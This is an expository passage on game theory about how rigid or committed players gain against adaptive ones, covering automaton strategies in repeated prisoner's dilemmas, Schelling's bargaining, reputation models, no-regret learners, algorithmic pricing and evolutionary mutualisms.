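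### Computing the best machine

The automaton player still has to find a good machine. *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) gives a general method for computing the best machine to use against a follower who also plays through a machine. It treats the problem as a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Computers solve such programs quickly even when they are large. According to *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022), the program maximizes the leader's payoff while guaranteeing the follower its security level, the same idea as in the formula for the ceiling.

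One of Zuo and Tang's two ways of solving the program is geometric. The outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma become the points (3, 3), (0, 4), (4, 0) and (1, 1), with the optimizer's payoff on the horizontal axis and the automaton player's on the vertical axis. The players can reach any average inside the four-sided figure with these corners, called the convex hull of the points. A vertical line at 1, the optimizer's holding level, cuts the upper edge between (0, 4) and (3, 3) at a height of 11/3. A game with more actions has more points, but the best division is still either at a corner or where the vertical line crosses an edge.

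Zuo and Tang extend the analysis from finite automata to machines with infinitely many states and machines that act at random. Acting at random lowers the follower's holding level in matching pennies, which raises the leader's ceiling from −1 to 0. The leader's ceiling in the prisoner's dilemma stays at 11/3.

They also study a leader whose machine can record more of the history than the follower's. Such a leader can find out which machine the follower uses by testing the possibilities, and then exploit it. This qualifies the idea that weakness is an advantage. The clever player loses out in Gilboa and Samet's game because it responds to a machine that is already fixed, but a clever player whose own machine is fixed first can benefit from its extra memory.

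This also works in finite games. Collina and colleagues compute near-optimal strategies for a leader in a game with a known number of rounds. The leader can't punish the follower after the last round, so they put the rounds that are worst for the follower at the beginning and the best ones at the end. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with the payoffs used so far, the leader defects for the first 66 rounds while the follower cooperates, both cooperate for the next 33, and in the last round the leader cooperates while the follower defects. If the follower departs from this plan, the leader defects in all the remaining rounds.

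The follower earns 103 points by following this plan and less by departing from it. It gets at most 100 if it departs in the first 66 rounds, at most 101 if it departs in the next 33, and 102 if it cooperates in the last round. The leader averages 3.63 points a round, close to the ceiling of 3⅔. The gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, and Collina and colleagues prove that in general no method can make it shrink faster.

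When the game has a fixed end, the leader earns more than it could in any equilibrium between unlimited players who can't bind themselves. Two such players defect in all 100 rounds and earn 1 each. The leader earns 3.63 because it is bound to cooperate in rounds when it would prefer to defect, including the last.

Collina and colleagues also show that computing a follower's best response is NP-hard in general, even when the leader's strategy runs in polynomial time, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. A best response to the strategies they construct, however, is easy to find. An opponent without computational limits could find the best response in either case. A real opponent might not, and the automaton player gains only if the opponent finds the reply that the machine was built to reward. This is easy with the four-state machine, since the best reply is just to keep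 cooperating.

With three players, the leader's task also becomes hard. The first player fixes its strategy, the second sees it and fixes its own, and the third responds to both. Collina and colleagues prove that even approximating the first player's best payoff is then NP-hard.

### Who chooses the machine

The gain depends on choosing a machine to which the optimizer's best reply leaves the automaton player better off. The machine needs only three states, but someone has to work out which one to use. A small machine picked at random would usually do much worse, because many small machines always cooperate or always defect, and the optimizer's best reply to either kind is to defect.

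The automaton player also has to know the optimizer's payoffs. Suppose the optimizer gets 5 from defecting against a cooperator, but the automaton player chose the four-state machine assuming this payoff was 4. The loop through A, P1 and P2 now earns the optimizer 5/3 per round, more than the 1.5 it gets from cooperating, so it repeatedly defects in A and accepts the punishment. The automaton player gets 0, 4 and 4 in these three rounds, an average of 2⅔ instead of 3.5. One more punishment state would have prevented this, because the loop would then earn the optimizer only 5/4 per round.

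A longer punishment is a low-risk precaution here, since it is never carried out if the optimizer cooperates. Misjudging the optimizer's holding level does more harm. If the optimizer gets 1.6 from mutual defection instead of 1, it does better by always defecting than by accepting 1.5, however long the punishment lasts, and both players end up in permanent defection. An automaton player who is unsure of these payoffs has to choose a less greedy routine than it would if it knew them.

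The machine could in principle be built to learn the optimizer's payoffs during play, but this is not as good as knowing them from the start. Collina and colleagues describe a pricing game in which a leader that starts without knowing the payoffs always earns less than one that knows them, even though the follower takes the best offer in each round.

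## Why inflexibility works as commitment, and when it backfires

The four-state machine earns 3.5 a round because the optimizer can't make it settle for less. Economists knew of this kind of advantage in ordinary bargaining long before Gilboa and Samet found it in a repeated game. If one negotiator can't concede, the other must either concede or go without a deal.

### The power to bind oneself

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account. Schelling imagines a seller who knows that a buyer values his house at $20,000. The buyer says he will pay $16,000 and no more, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he has to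 take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The buyer has won by making some of his own options worse. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his short 1993 retrospect, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The seller can undo a bet of this kind by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, in which case the third party gets nothing. The bet then only moves the bargaining to someone else. The shop owner who leaves a clerk with two lines of instructions has the same problem, because a competitor who fails to persuade the clerk can telephone the owner. The automaton player in Gilboa and Samet's model avoids this problem because nobody can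 change the automaton once play begins.

Schelling's essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a later edition, Schelling (1980) argues that being openly rational, well informed or in full control of one's actions isn't always an advantage. The secret ballot is one of his examples. A voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, but nobody can usefully threaten her either. Similarly, a negotiator with full authority to make concessions may do worse than one whose board has forbidden them and can't meet again for months.

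Schelling uses a term from accident law to explain what these cases have in common. The party with the "last clear chance" is the one who could still have prevented the accident after the other no longer could. A player who commits leaves its opponent with the last clear chance, and the opponent must then choose between the outcome the committed player wants and one that is bad for both.

### Leaders and followers

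Game theorists model such cases with a leader, who fixes a strategy first, and a follower, who plays a best response. The leader payoff is the most a player can earn as the leader. This is often called the Stackelberg model, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 applied it to two firms choosing how much to produce.

Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 100 minus the two firms' total output. If the firms choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 33⅓, which gives each a profit of 1,111. If one firm can fix its output first, it does best to produce 50. Its rival's best response is 25, the price falls to 25, and the profits are 1,250 for the leader and 625 for the follower.

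To gain from commitment in the prisoner's dilemma, a leader needs to fix a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. In a single round, a leader who commits to cooperating gets 0, because the follower defects, and a leader who commits to defecting gets 1, the same as without any commitment. Schelling gives small games that separate the two kinds of commitment. In one, committing to a choice only lets the player move first, which is worth nothing there, while committing to a conditional reply wins the game. In another, the player has to make a threat and a promise together, because the opponent would gain nothing by complying if the player were free to take advantage of it afterwards.

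The four-state machine combines the threat of two rounds of defection, in P1 and P2, with the promise of cooperation in state A every other round. A machine that always defects offers no such promise, so the optimizer has no reason to cooperate with it.

A flexible player would find the promise harder to keep than the threat. While the optimizer cooperates through P1 and P2, the automaton player earns 4 a round, so it benefits from punishing. In state A it earns 3 and could earn 4 by defecting. Defecting there would lower its long-run payoff, because the optimizer would notice and stop cooperating, but a flexible player who cared mainly about the next few rounds might do it anyway, whereas an automaton can't deviate from its rule.

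### Four conditions

Inflexibility pays if four conditions hold together:

1. The player really can't change its strategy.
2. The opponent knows the strategy or can learn it.
3. The opponent can adapt to the strategy, and does.
4. The strategy is a good one to be fixed on.

The two firms show what happens when any of these fails.

| Situation | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's profit |
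|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 50 | 25 | 1,250 |
| The leader can still revise its output, and the rival knows it | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 1,111 |
| The rival doesn't learn of the commitment, or learns of it and doesn't adapt | 50 | 33⅓ | 833 |
| The leader has fixed on too little | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| The leader has fixed on too much | 90 | 5 | 450 |

The leader has to be unable to change its output because, once the rival has settled on 25, the leader could earn more (1,406) by cutting its own output to 37½. A rival who expects that cut won't settle on 25 in the first place. If the rival never hears of the commitment, the leader is worse off than if it had made none, which is why Schelling calls an invisible commitment a needless surrender of flexibility.

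In Gilboa and Samet's game, the first three conditions hold by construction, because the automaton never changes and the optimizer's dominant strategy is to learn which machine it faces and adapt to it. The fourth condition holds if the automaton player chooses its machine well.

Outside the model, each condition can be hard to meet. Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves. He thought the practical question was mostly who can commit, by what means, and how sure the other side can be of the commitment. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresents the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam because he saw it through microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War. If that is right, the logic of the house sale may still be sound, but his best-known cases are weak evidence that states behave like the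 buyer and the seller.

### Incapacity as a threat

A player who lacks an ability is automatically committed to not using it. Seeman's factoring game is a version of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way and both do badly if neither does. The player with the ordinary computer gets 3 because its opponent has to factor the number or lose 10. If it had a quantum computer, it could also end up in either of two equilibria that give it only 1. In one, it factors and its opponent doesn't. In the other, each factors with probability 11/13, so about once in 42 games neither does and both lose 10.

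Seeman concludes that the weaker player should refuse a free quantum computer, but he compares that player's worst equilibrium with and without one. Nothing in the game implies that the players would leave the equilibrium that gives the weaker player 3 if it accepted. The ordinary computer guarantees that payoff, which matters much more to a player who expects to be bullied than to one who expects to get its way.

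His subsidy game, in which 2 extra points for one action cut player 1's payoff from 3 to 0, doesn't depend on this choice, because it has only one equilibrium before the subsidy and only one after it. Player 1 chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Blue | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the subsidy, player 2 expects player 1 to choose blue and so chooses left. With it, player 1 earns 4 from red against left and 0 against right, which makes red dominant, so player 2 chooses right. Player 1 then gets 0 and player 2 gets 2, and their total payoff falls from 4 to 2.

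Player 1 loses here because it can no longer convince player 2 that it will choose blue. If it could keep the subsidy and also commit to blue, it would still get 3. It could do better by committing to choose red at random with probability slightly below two-thirds, since left would remain player 2's best response and player 1 would average almost 3⅔. A leader never loses when its own payoffs rise, because the follower's best responses depend only on the follower's payoffs. Higher payoffs can hurt only a player who can't commit, by changing what the opponent expects that player to do.

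Seeman proves that improving a player's payoffs in a game of pure competition can't hurt that player, even if the other player's payoffs also change arbitrarily. He extends the theorem to games where payoffs before costs always add up to the same total and only one player has costs for using certain actions. The theorem fails when both players have such costs. In his example, payoffs before costs add up to 6, one of player 1's actions costs it 1.5, and one of player 2's costs it 3.5. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal chances, and player 1 averages 2.5. Removing the cost of player 1's action makes that action dominant. Player 2 can then count on player 1 to use it and respond to it, so player 1 gets only 2.

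People can also fake an incapacity. Seeman describes a school that uses a ten-question test to pick students for an honours class. Passing either class is worth 100 to a student, and each question answered is worth 1. A moderately able student who answers every question is put in the honours class and ends up with 101, after subtracting the effort of the test and the harder course. If she stops at six questions, the school takes her for a slow student, and she passes the regular class easily and ends up with 106. The school never finds out, because everyone it puts in the honours class passes. A fake automaton is less of a problem for an optimizer, which keeps testing its opponent forever. The faker has to keep behaving exactly like the machine, so it makes no difference to the optimizer whether the machine is real.

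### Being mistaken for a rigid player

Economists usually study faked rigidity under the name "reputation." David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published the founding models in 1982. In a typical version, a chain of shops faces a series of possible competitors, one in each town. A competitor gets 1 if it enters and the chain tolerates it, loses 1 if the chain starts a price war, and gets 0 if it stays out. A price war costs the chain more than tolerating a competitor does. So if everyone knows that the chain is flexible and the number of towns is finite, the backward reasoning that rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length also rules out price wars, and every competitor enters.

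Now suppose the competitors think there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain's managers always fight, whatever it costs them. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half. If the chain then fights, the probability that its managers are rigid at least doubles, by Bayes' rule, because rigid managers were certain to fight and the overall chance of a fight was no more than one half. After six price wars the probability is at least 64 per cent, and no further competitor enters. More generally, let $\mu$ be the initial probability of rigidity and $q$ the highest chance of a price war at which a competitor still enters. The number of price wars $k$ then satisfies

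$$\frac{\mu}{q^{k}}\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k\le\frac{\ln(1/\mu)}{\ln(1/q)} .$$

A flexible chain that always fights therefore faces at most six price wars, whether it has a hundred towns or a million. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended this argument to a large class of games in 1989. They showed that a sufficiently patient player facing a series of one-time opponents earns at least close to what it could get by committing to its best single action, as long as the opponents think it might be rigidly fixed on that action.

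The chain profits because its competitors don't know whether it is flexible, and they would all enter if they learned that it is. The automaton player, by contrast, gains because the optimizer ends up responding to the machine as if it had read the design, and so accepts 1.5 a round. Publishing the design would only make this happen sooner.

A reputation also tends to wear off. Monte (2009), in *Learning under Bounded Memory*, starts from a result that after a long enough history, play must be an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the player's type. He shows that for a certain class of games, this result depends on the observer having unlimited memory. If the game is noisy enough, an observer with bounded memory may never learn anything, and a false reputation can last. Limited memory then hurts the observer, because the opponent can keep bluffing.

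The difference between being limited and being committed matters when applying Gilboa and Samet's result to forgetful people. A player with a poor memory who decides afresh in every round is limited but not committed. Such a player will do what seems best at each point, and an opponent can take that into account. The automaton player chooses its whole rule before play and can't reconsider it, so it is both limited and committed.

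### Being fixed on the wrong strategy

Inflexibility backfires most simply when the rigid player is soft. A machine that always cooperates gets 0 from an optimizer. Player 1 in Seeman's subsidy game has the same problem after the subsidy, since player 2 can rely on it to choose red. The four-state machine needs an opponent that can learn and adapt, but that same ability lets the opponent exploit a soft player.

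A shop owner writing instructions can pick a better strategy, but many rigid players did not choose theirs. A firm bound by an old regulation, or a person with a fixed habit, is as committed as Schelling's buyer but may be committed to a bad strategy. A player stuck with a bad strategy would do better with flexibility, though the best possible commitment would be better still.

A good commitment also may not have to be tough. Suppose the two firms set prices instead of quantities, and each sells 60 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they choose at the same time, each charges 20 and earns 800.

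| Leader's price | Rival's best price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.75 | 731 | 703 |
| 20 | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| 21.43 | 20.36 | 804 | 829 |

A firm that commits to an aggressively low price pulls its rival's price down and loses profit. Its best commitment is to a slightly higher price than usual, and even then the follower gains more than the leader. When firms choose quantities instead, the leader's aggression makes the rival back off, so the leader gains. Economists call actions strategic complements when a tougher choice by one player makes the other want to be tougher too, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other want to give way. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) study two sides bargaining over a contested resource under the threat of conflict. With risk-averse players, they find strategic complements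 if conflict would do little damage and striking first brings a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. This suggests that showing rigidity is most likely to make the other side back down when a fight would do great damage or striking first brings little advantage.

### When both players are rigid

Inflexibility backfires when both players commit, because neither adapts to the other. If both firms fix their output at 50, the price is 0 and neither earns anything. Two copies of the four-state machine also do badly against each other. Both cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. Each treats the other's defection as a breach and moves to P1, where it stays until the other cooperates. Neither ever does, so both earn 1 per round from then on, while two flexible players could have earned 3 each.

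Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If people bargain face to face, the first to say the words wins. If they bargain by letter, each may have signed a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale at any price. He adds that the danger of such a stalemate is a reason not to commit.

*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes two parachutists who land in the mountains and have to meet. One of them breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive, announces where he is, and waits while the other does all the walking. A reader asks what happens if both have read Schelling, and others reply that the game becomes Chicken, with an equilibrium in which each breaks his radio with some probability. Suppose each gains 10 points from meeting, and the whole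 walk takes away 4 points, which they would normally split. If neither breaks his radio, each gets 8. If only one does, he gets 10 and the other gets 6. If both do, neither hears where the other is, and both get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each breaks his radio a quarter of the time and averages 7.5, which is less than the 8 each would get if the radios couldn't be broken.

Another reader objects that in real life the saboteur would probably wreck the transmitter too, or sit for days on the wrong hill giving useless directions. This is a fair objection to deliberate rigidity in general, because a player who can't receive messages also can't correct its own mistakes.

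A collision doesn't have to be permanent. Neither side gains from its commitment any more, and Schelling points out that both then want a way out, although they disagree about which one. He suggests helping the opponent to reinterpret its old position so that it can retreat without seeming to. Machines can't do this unless their designer has provided for it. The four-state machine forgives only after its opponent cooperates twice in a row, which an identical machine will never do once the two have collided.

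Only one player in Gilboa and Samet's model is an automaton, so two rigid players never clash. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a rigid player to come out ahead when its opponent is also limited or has bound itself in some other way.

### When the leader is too predictable

Matching pennies is the extreme case of a game that rewards unpredictability, and the automaton player loses every round. The same problem arises in games that aren't purely competitive. Suppose a guard can watch one of two gates each night. If an intruder tries the unwatched gate, the intruder gains 1 and the guard loses 1. If the intruder tries the watched gate, the intruder loses 2 and the guard gets 0. If the intruder stays at home, both get 0.

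A guard who flips a coin every night to choose which gate to watch makes an attempt worth −½ to the intruder on average, so the intruder stays at home. A deterministic guard gets robbed every night once the intruder has worked out the schedule, however elaborate it is. Threats don't help, because the intruder can always use the gate the guard isn't watching. The deterministic guard meets the first three conditions for successful commitment but gets −1 instead of 0.

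von Stengel and Zamir's theorem that a leader does at least as well as in equilibrium avoids this problem by letting the leader commit to probabilities. The follower learns that the guard flips a coin, but not how it will land. Their result holds not only for Nash equilibria but also for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

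How much a leader gains by binding itself to one definite action in a single-round game is limited in another way. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that if the best of all possible commitments is a single action, then that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium, provided the game has no exact ties of certain kinds. The reason is fairly simple. If the leader had a better action against that reply, it could commit to playing the better action a small fraction of the time. The follower's reply wouldn't change, and the leader would earn more. In such games, then, a commitment to a single action can do no more than pick out the leader's favourite equilibrium, as not factoring does in Seeman's game. (The argument needs finite lists of actions. In the example with quantities, the rival adjusts its output to even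 the smallest shift.)

Deterministic leaders can do better in repeated games than in single-round games because they can make their actions depend on the follower's past behaviour. The four-state machine gets 3.5 in a game whose single round has only one equilibrium, which gives 1. Randomizing raises the most a leader can get only if a mixture can hold the follower's payoff lower than any single action can, as it does for the guard but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A player limited to deterministic machines can therefore still gain in games where it can reward and punish the follower, but it needs a way to randomize in games of hide and seek.

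### When the optimizer would gain by refusing to learn

The optimizer, by contrast, loses because its rival knows it will adapt. In the example with quantities, a firm that adapts to a leader's output of 50 earns 625. If the rival knew that the firm would produce 33⅓ whatever happened, the rival's best response would be to produce 33⅓ too, and each would earn 1,111. The optimizer would also do better in the prisoner's dilemma if it were known to play tit-for-tat against everyone.

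Refusing to adapt when adapting is dominant may or may not be rational, depending on what the refusal can influence. The argument against refusing is that the optimizer already faces a particular machine, and refusing can't change which one. Since adapting is dominant, refusing can't raise the optimizer's payoff against any machine.

The argument for refusing to adapt is that the automaton player chose the machine because it expected the optimizer to adapt. Dominance leaves out any effect that the optimizer's strategy has on that choice. If the automaton player observes the optimizer's strategy before choosing, a known tit-for-tat player gets 3 and a known optimizer gets 1.5, so refusing is better. Schelling makes the same argument when he writes that it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself "not altogether rational".

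Both arguments are valid, but they apply at different times. A visible and irreversible refusal to learn helps the opponent if it comes before the automaton player has chosen, but afterwards it only loses points. Schelling likewise says that anyone who expects a threat should show disbelief or obstinacy before the other side has committed itself, and that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if nobody can withdraw the threat.

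The difficulty for the optimizer is to make its refusal believable. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. An opponent with unlimited computing power is in the same position. The automaton player knows that the optimizer could work out the best response to any machine, and that it would gain by using it. An optimizer that could truly bind itself would have become a leader, and the game would no longer be the one that Gilboa and Samet analysed. (An opponent that merely learns slowly may be partly committed without intending it.)

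An optimizer that can bind itself could still learn which machine it faces and adapt as usual, but commit to defecting forever if its best response would give it less than some minimum. If that minimum were 2.9, the automaton player's best choice would be a machine that gives the optimizer 2.9 and the automaton player about 3.03. The optimizer could even raise its minimum to just under 11/3, and the automaton player would still do slightly better by complying than by accepting permanent defection. The payoffs would then be almost the exact reverse of those that Gilboa and Samet's result leads to.

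Such a policy lowers the optimizer's payoff against opponents who ignore it. Suppose an optimizer plays many automaton players in turn and is known to defect forever against any machine that would give it less than 3 points a round. Opponents who take the warning seriously use tit-for-tat, and the optimizer earns 3 a round against them. The others use the four-state machine anyway, and the optimizer earns 1 a round against them instead of the 1.5 it could have had. The policy raises its average payoff if more than a quarter of the opponents take the warning seriously. If all of them had committed to the four-state machine before hearing of the policy, the optimizer would lose half a point a round with no gain.

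## Who adapts to whom when both players learn or evolve

The automaton player gains in Gilboa and Samet's game because its machine stays the same while the optimizer adapts. In most real contests both sides change. A shop revises its prices and its competitor revises in return, so neither has a final strategy for the other to work out. The weaker player might keep its advantage simply because it is weak, or the advantage might go to whichever player adapts less, however clever that player is. These explanations predict different results when the weaker player is the one that learns.

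### Leading a player who learns

A player's regret is how much more the best single action would have earned in total if played in every round against the same opponent moves. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. One simple way to achieve this is to keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and mostly play the action with the highest total. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an optimizer can earn against such a learner in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

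Suppose that a supplier, the optimizer, repeatedly sells to a buyer who learns. The supplier's payoff is listed first.

| | Buyer orders little | Buyer orders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Good quality | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

In a single round, poor quality earns the supplier 1 more whatever the buyer orders, so the buyer orders little and the supplier gets 2. If the supplier could commit to good quality in slightly more than half of deliveries, chosen at random, the buyer's best response would be a large order. The supplier would then earn almost 3.5, its leader payoff.

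Against a no-regret buyer, the supplier can deliver good quality in a random 55 per cent of rounds, whatever the buyer does, without announcing it. A large order then earns the buyer 1.1 on average and a small one 1, so every small order adds 0.1 to the buyer's regret. If the buyer's regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000, the square root of a million, the buyer has placed at most 10,000 small orders and the supplier averages at least 3.43. A greedier supplier might deliver good quality only 51 per cent of the time, but each small order would then add only 0.02 to the buyer's regret. The buyer could place up to 50,000 small orders, and the supplier could be sure of averaging only 3.39.

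Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can get as close as it likes to its leader payoff against any no-regret learner, in any two-player game where none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer can do. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that the optimizer only has to play its leader strategy in every round.

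This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from not adapting. The supplier may be far more sophisticated than the buyer, but it needs that sophistication only once, to work out the right mixture. After that it behaves like a very simple machine, and the buyer does all the adapting.

The prisoner's dilemma falls outside the theorem because cooperation is dominated, and there the four-state machine does badly against a no-regret learner. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating against the same move, so each cooperation adds 1 to the learner's regret. The learner must cooperate in a shrinking share of rounds, so the machine spends almost all its time punishing and both average about 1. The learner compares its actions against the moves the machine actually made and ignores how the machine would have responded to cooperation. The automaton player's 3.5 depends on an opponent who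 understands that the machine reacts.

### Getting more than the leader payoff

Deng and colleagues identify three cases in which the optimizer can't beat its leader payoff in the long run: the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the learner has only two actions, or the learner meets a stricter standard called no swap regret. The buyer has two actions, so the supplier can't average more than 3.5 in the long run.

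With three actions, a learner can lose much more. The following game is theirs, with their variable bonus set to 0.01. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's leader payoff is 0. If it plays bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses middle. If it plays bottom less than half the time, right gives the optimizer less than 0.

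Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimizer plays top for 500 rounds. Left's total rises to 5, right's stays at 0 and middle's falls to −500, so the learner plays left. The optimizer then switches to bottom. Left's total drops below 0 within six rounds, and the learner moves to right. Middle's total rises by 1 per round but catches up with right's only at the end. The optimizer earns 2 in nearly all of the last 500 rounds, an average of almost 1 over the whole game.

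The learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds. But it would have earned nearly 500 if it had played middle whenever it played right. An algorithm with no swap regret avoids this mistake, because it does at least as well as if it had replaced every use of one action with another. Such an algorithm therefore limits the optimizer to its leader payoff, although the learner remains the follower.

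The optimizer's guarantee also weakens when there are more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer gets less than its leader payoff, which assumes that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium. The optimizer can still guarantee a lower payoff, which assumes that they respond with a correlated equilibrium.

### High prices without threats

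In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to two sellers of the same product. Each picks a price from an evenly spaced list between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and equal prices split it. Production costs nothing, and buyers purchase the same total amount at any price. In a single round, competition drives both prices down to the lowest or second-lowest on the list, which means at most 2 cents if the list runs from 1 cent to a dollar in 1-cent steps.

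One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other, the optimizer, then chooses how to price against it. Suppose the optimizer draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round. A learner charging p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge ½ and earns ¼. The optimizer sells whenever it draws a price below ½, which earns it ⅛ on average. Buyers pay ⅜ on average instead of almost nothing.

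The optimizer can do better with a different distribution, and a version with continuous prices shows how. Let the chance that the optimizer's price exceeds p be c/p, for prices from c up to 1. The learner then earns c at every price in that range, and a tiny adjustment is enough to make it charge just under 1. The optimizer earns

$$\int_c^1 p\cdot\frac{c}{p^2}\,dp = c\ln\frac{1}{c},$$

which is largest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and the average price is about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same numbers by computer for lists of up to 200 prices. What they prove is weaker. If the optimizer does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers' revenues stay above some fixed share of the maximum however fine the list is, but the share they prove for the optimizer is only about 1 per cent.

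Although the learner moved first, it became the follower because it had deployed a rule for adapting. It earns as much as the optimizer here, and buyers pay for both sellers' gains. The optimizer's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so they can't contain a threat. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that if the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. This challenges the common view among economists that high prices without threats must come from a failure to optimize.

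If both sellers use standard no-regret algorithms that favour whichever price has done best so far, prices eventually become competitive. But with a list of 20 prices, the proof guarantees this only after more than 10⁷⁸ rounds. The algorithms may converge much sooner, though the theorem doesn't show that they would do so within the life of any real market.

### Sellers who reprice at different speeds

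A seller can also be slow because its software rarely changes prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) tracked the prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. The fast retailers reacted to the weekly ones' changes within two or three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30 per cent more. Differences in customers could explain part of this gap, but Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not a main cause.

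In the model, the fast firm always ends up playing a best response to the slow firm's current price. The slow firm knows this, so it has less reason to cut its price. In the example, each firm sells 1 − p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The table shows how the result depends on the share of sales made after the fast firm reacts.

| Share of sales after the reaction | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
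|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal speeds) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| All | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.56 |

Slowness works as a commitment, but the fast firm gains more from it, as the follower did in the earlier pricing example. A firm still does better by being slow than by matching a fast rival's speed. If both firms were fast, either would give up as much as 8 per cent of its profit to become the slow one in the middle row. If both were slow, either would give up as much as 21 per cent to become the fast one. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms free to choose their speeds would choose different ones. Their model, fitted to the five retailers, predicts prices 5 per cent higher than if all had set prices simultaneously. This figure depends on the model, because nobody observed the same market with equal speeds.

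A fast firm can do better still if it also commits to a rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) studies a firm that fixes its algorithm for many periods and faces a slower rival that cares only about its current profit. The idea applies to the bottom row of the table. In that example, some customers stop buying once the two prices average more than 1.5, so colluding firms would each charge 1.5 and earn 1.5. Suppose the fast firm's rule is to charge 1.339 if the slow firm charges 1.661, and to play its ordinary best response to any other price. The slow firm earns 1.125 by charging 1.661, and no other price would earn it more. The fast firm earns 1.77, more than it would from collusion.

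The fast firm's ordinary best response to 1.661 is 1.331. The rule moves its price less than a hundredth from that, to reward the slow firm for charging more. Without that concession, the slow firm would return to 1.5. The rule resembles the four-state machine because it rewards one action and punishes all others, but here the firm with the better technology uses it. In this model, commitment and computing power are most profitable together.

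Brown and MacKay find that commitment without speed raises prices too, but most of the extra profit goes to the uncommitted rival. Speed matters because the fast firm can punish a price cut before the rival has earned much from it. This works even if the rival doesn't know that it faces an algorithm, sees only its own prices and profits, and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raised its profit. Whenever it cuts its price, the fast firm cuts too, so the rival gains few customers and learns to charge more. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a rival using a learning rule quickly arrived at the outcome the fast firm wanted.

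### Species that evolve at different speeds

Natural selection can produce the same contest without any planning. In a mutualism, two species exchange services that benefit both, as corals do with the algae living inside them. Biologists call it the Red Queen effect when the faster-evolving species gets the larger share of the benefits. In 2003, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann argued that the slower-evolving species can get the larger share instead, and named this the Red King effect.

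Suppose that each individual either demands a large share or accepts a small one. When a demanding individual meets an accepting one, they get 6 and 4. Two accepting individuals get 5 each, and two demanding ones get nothing. If a share y of the other species is demanding, then demanding pays better when

$$6(1-y) > 5(1-y)+4y,$$

that is, when y is below one-fifth. Let half of each species be demanding at the start. Accepting then pays better in both, so both become less demanding. The fast species drops below one-fifth first. Demanding now pays better in the slow species, which turns back and becomes demanding, while the fast species goes on becoming more accepting. The slow species ends up with 6 and the fast one with 4.

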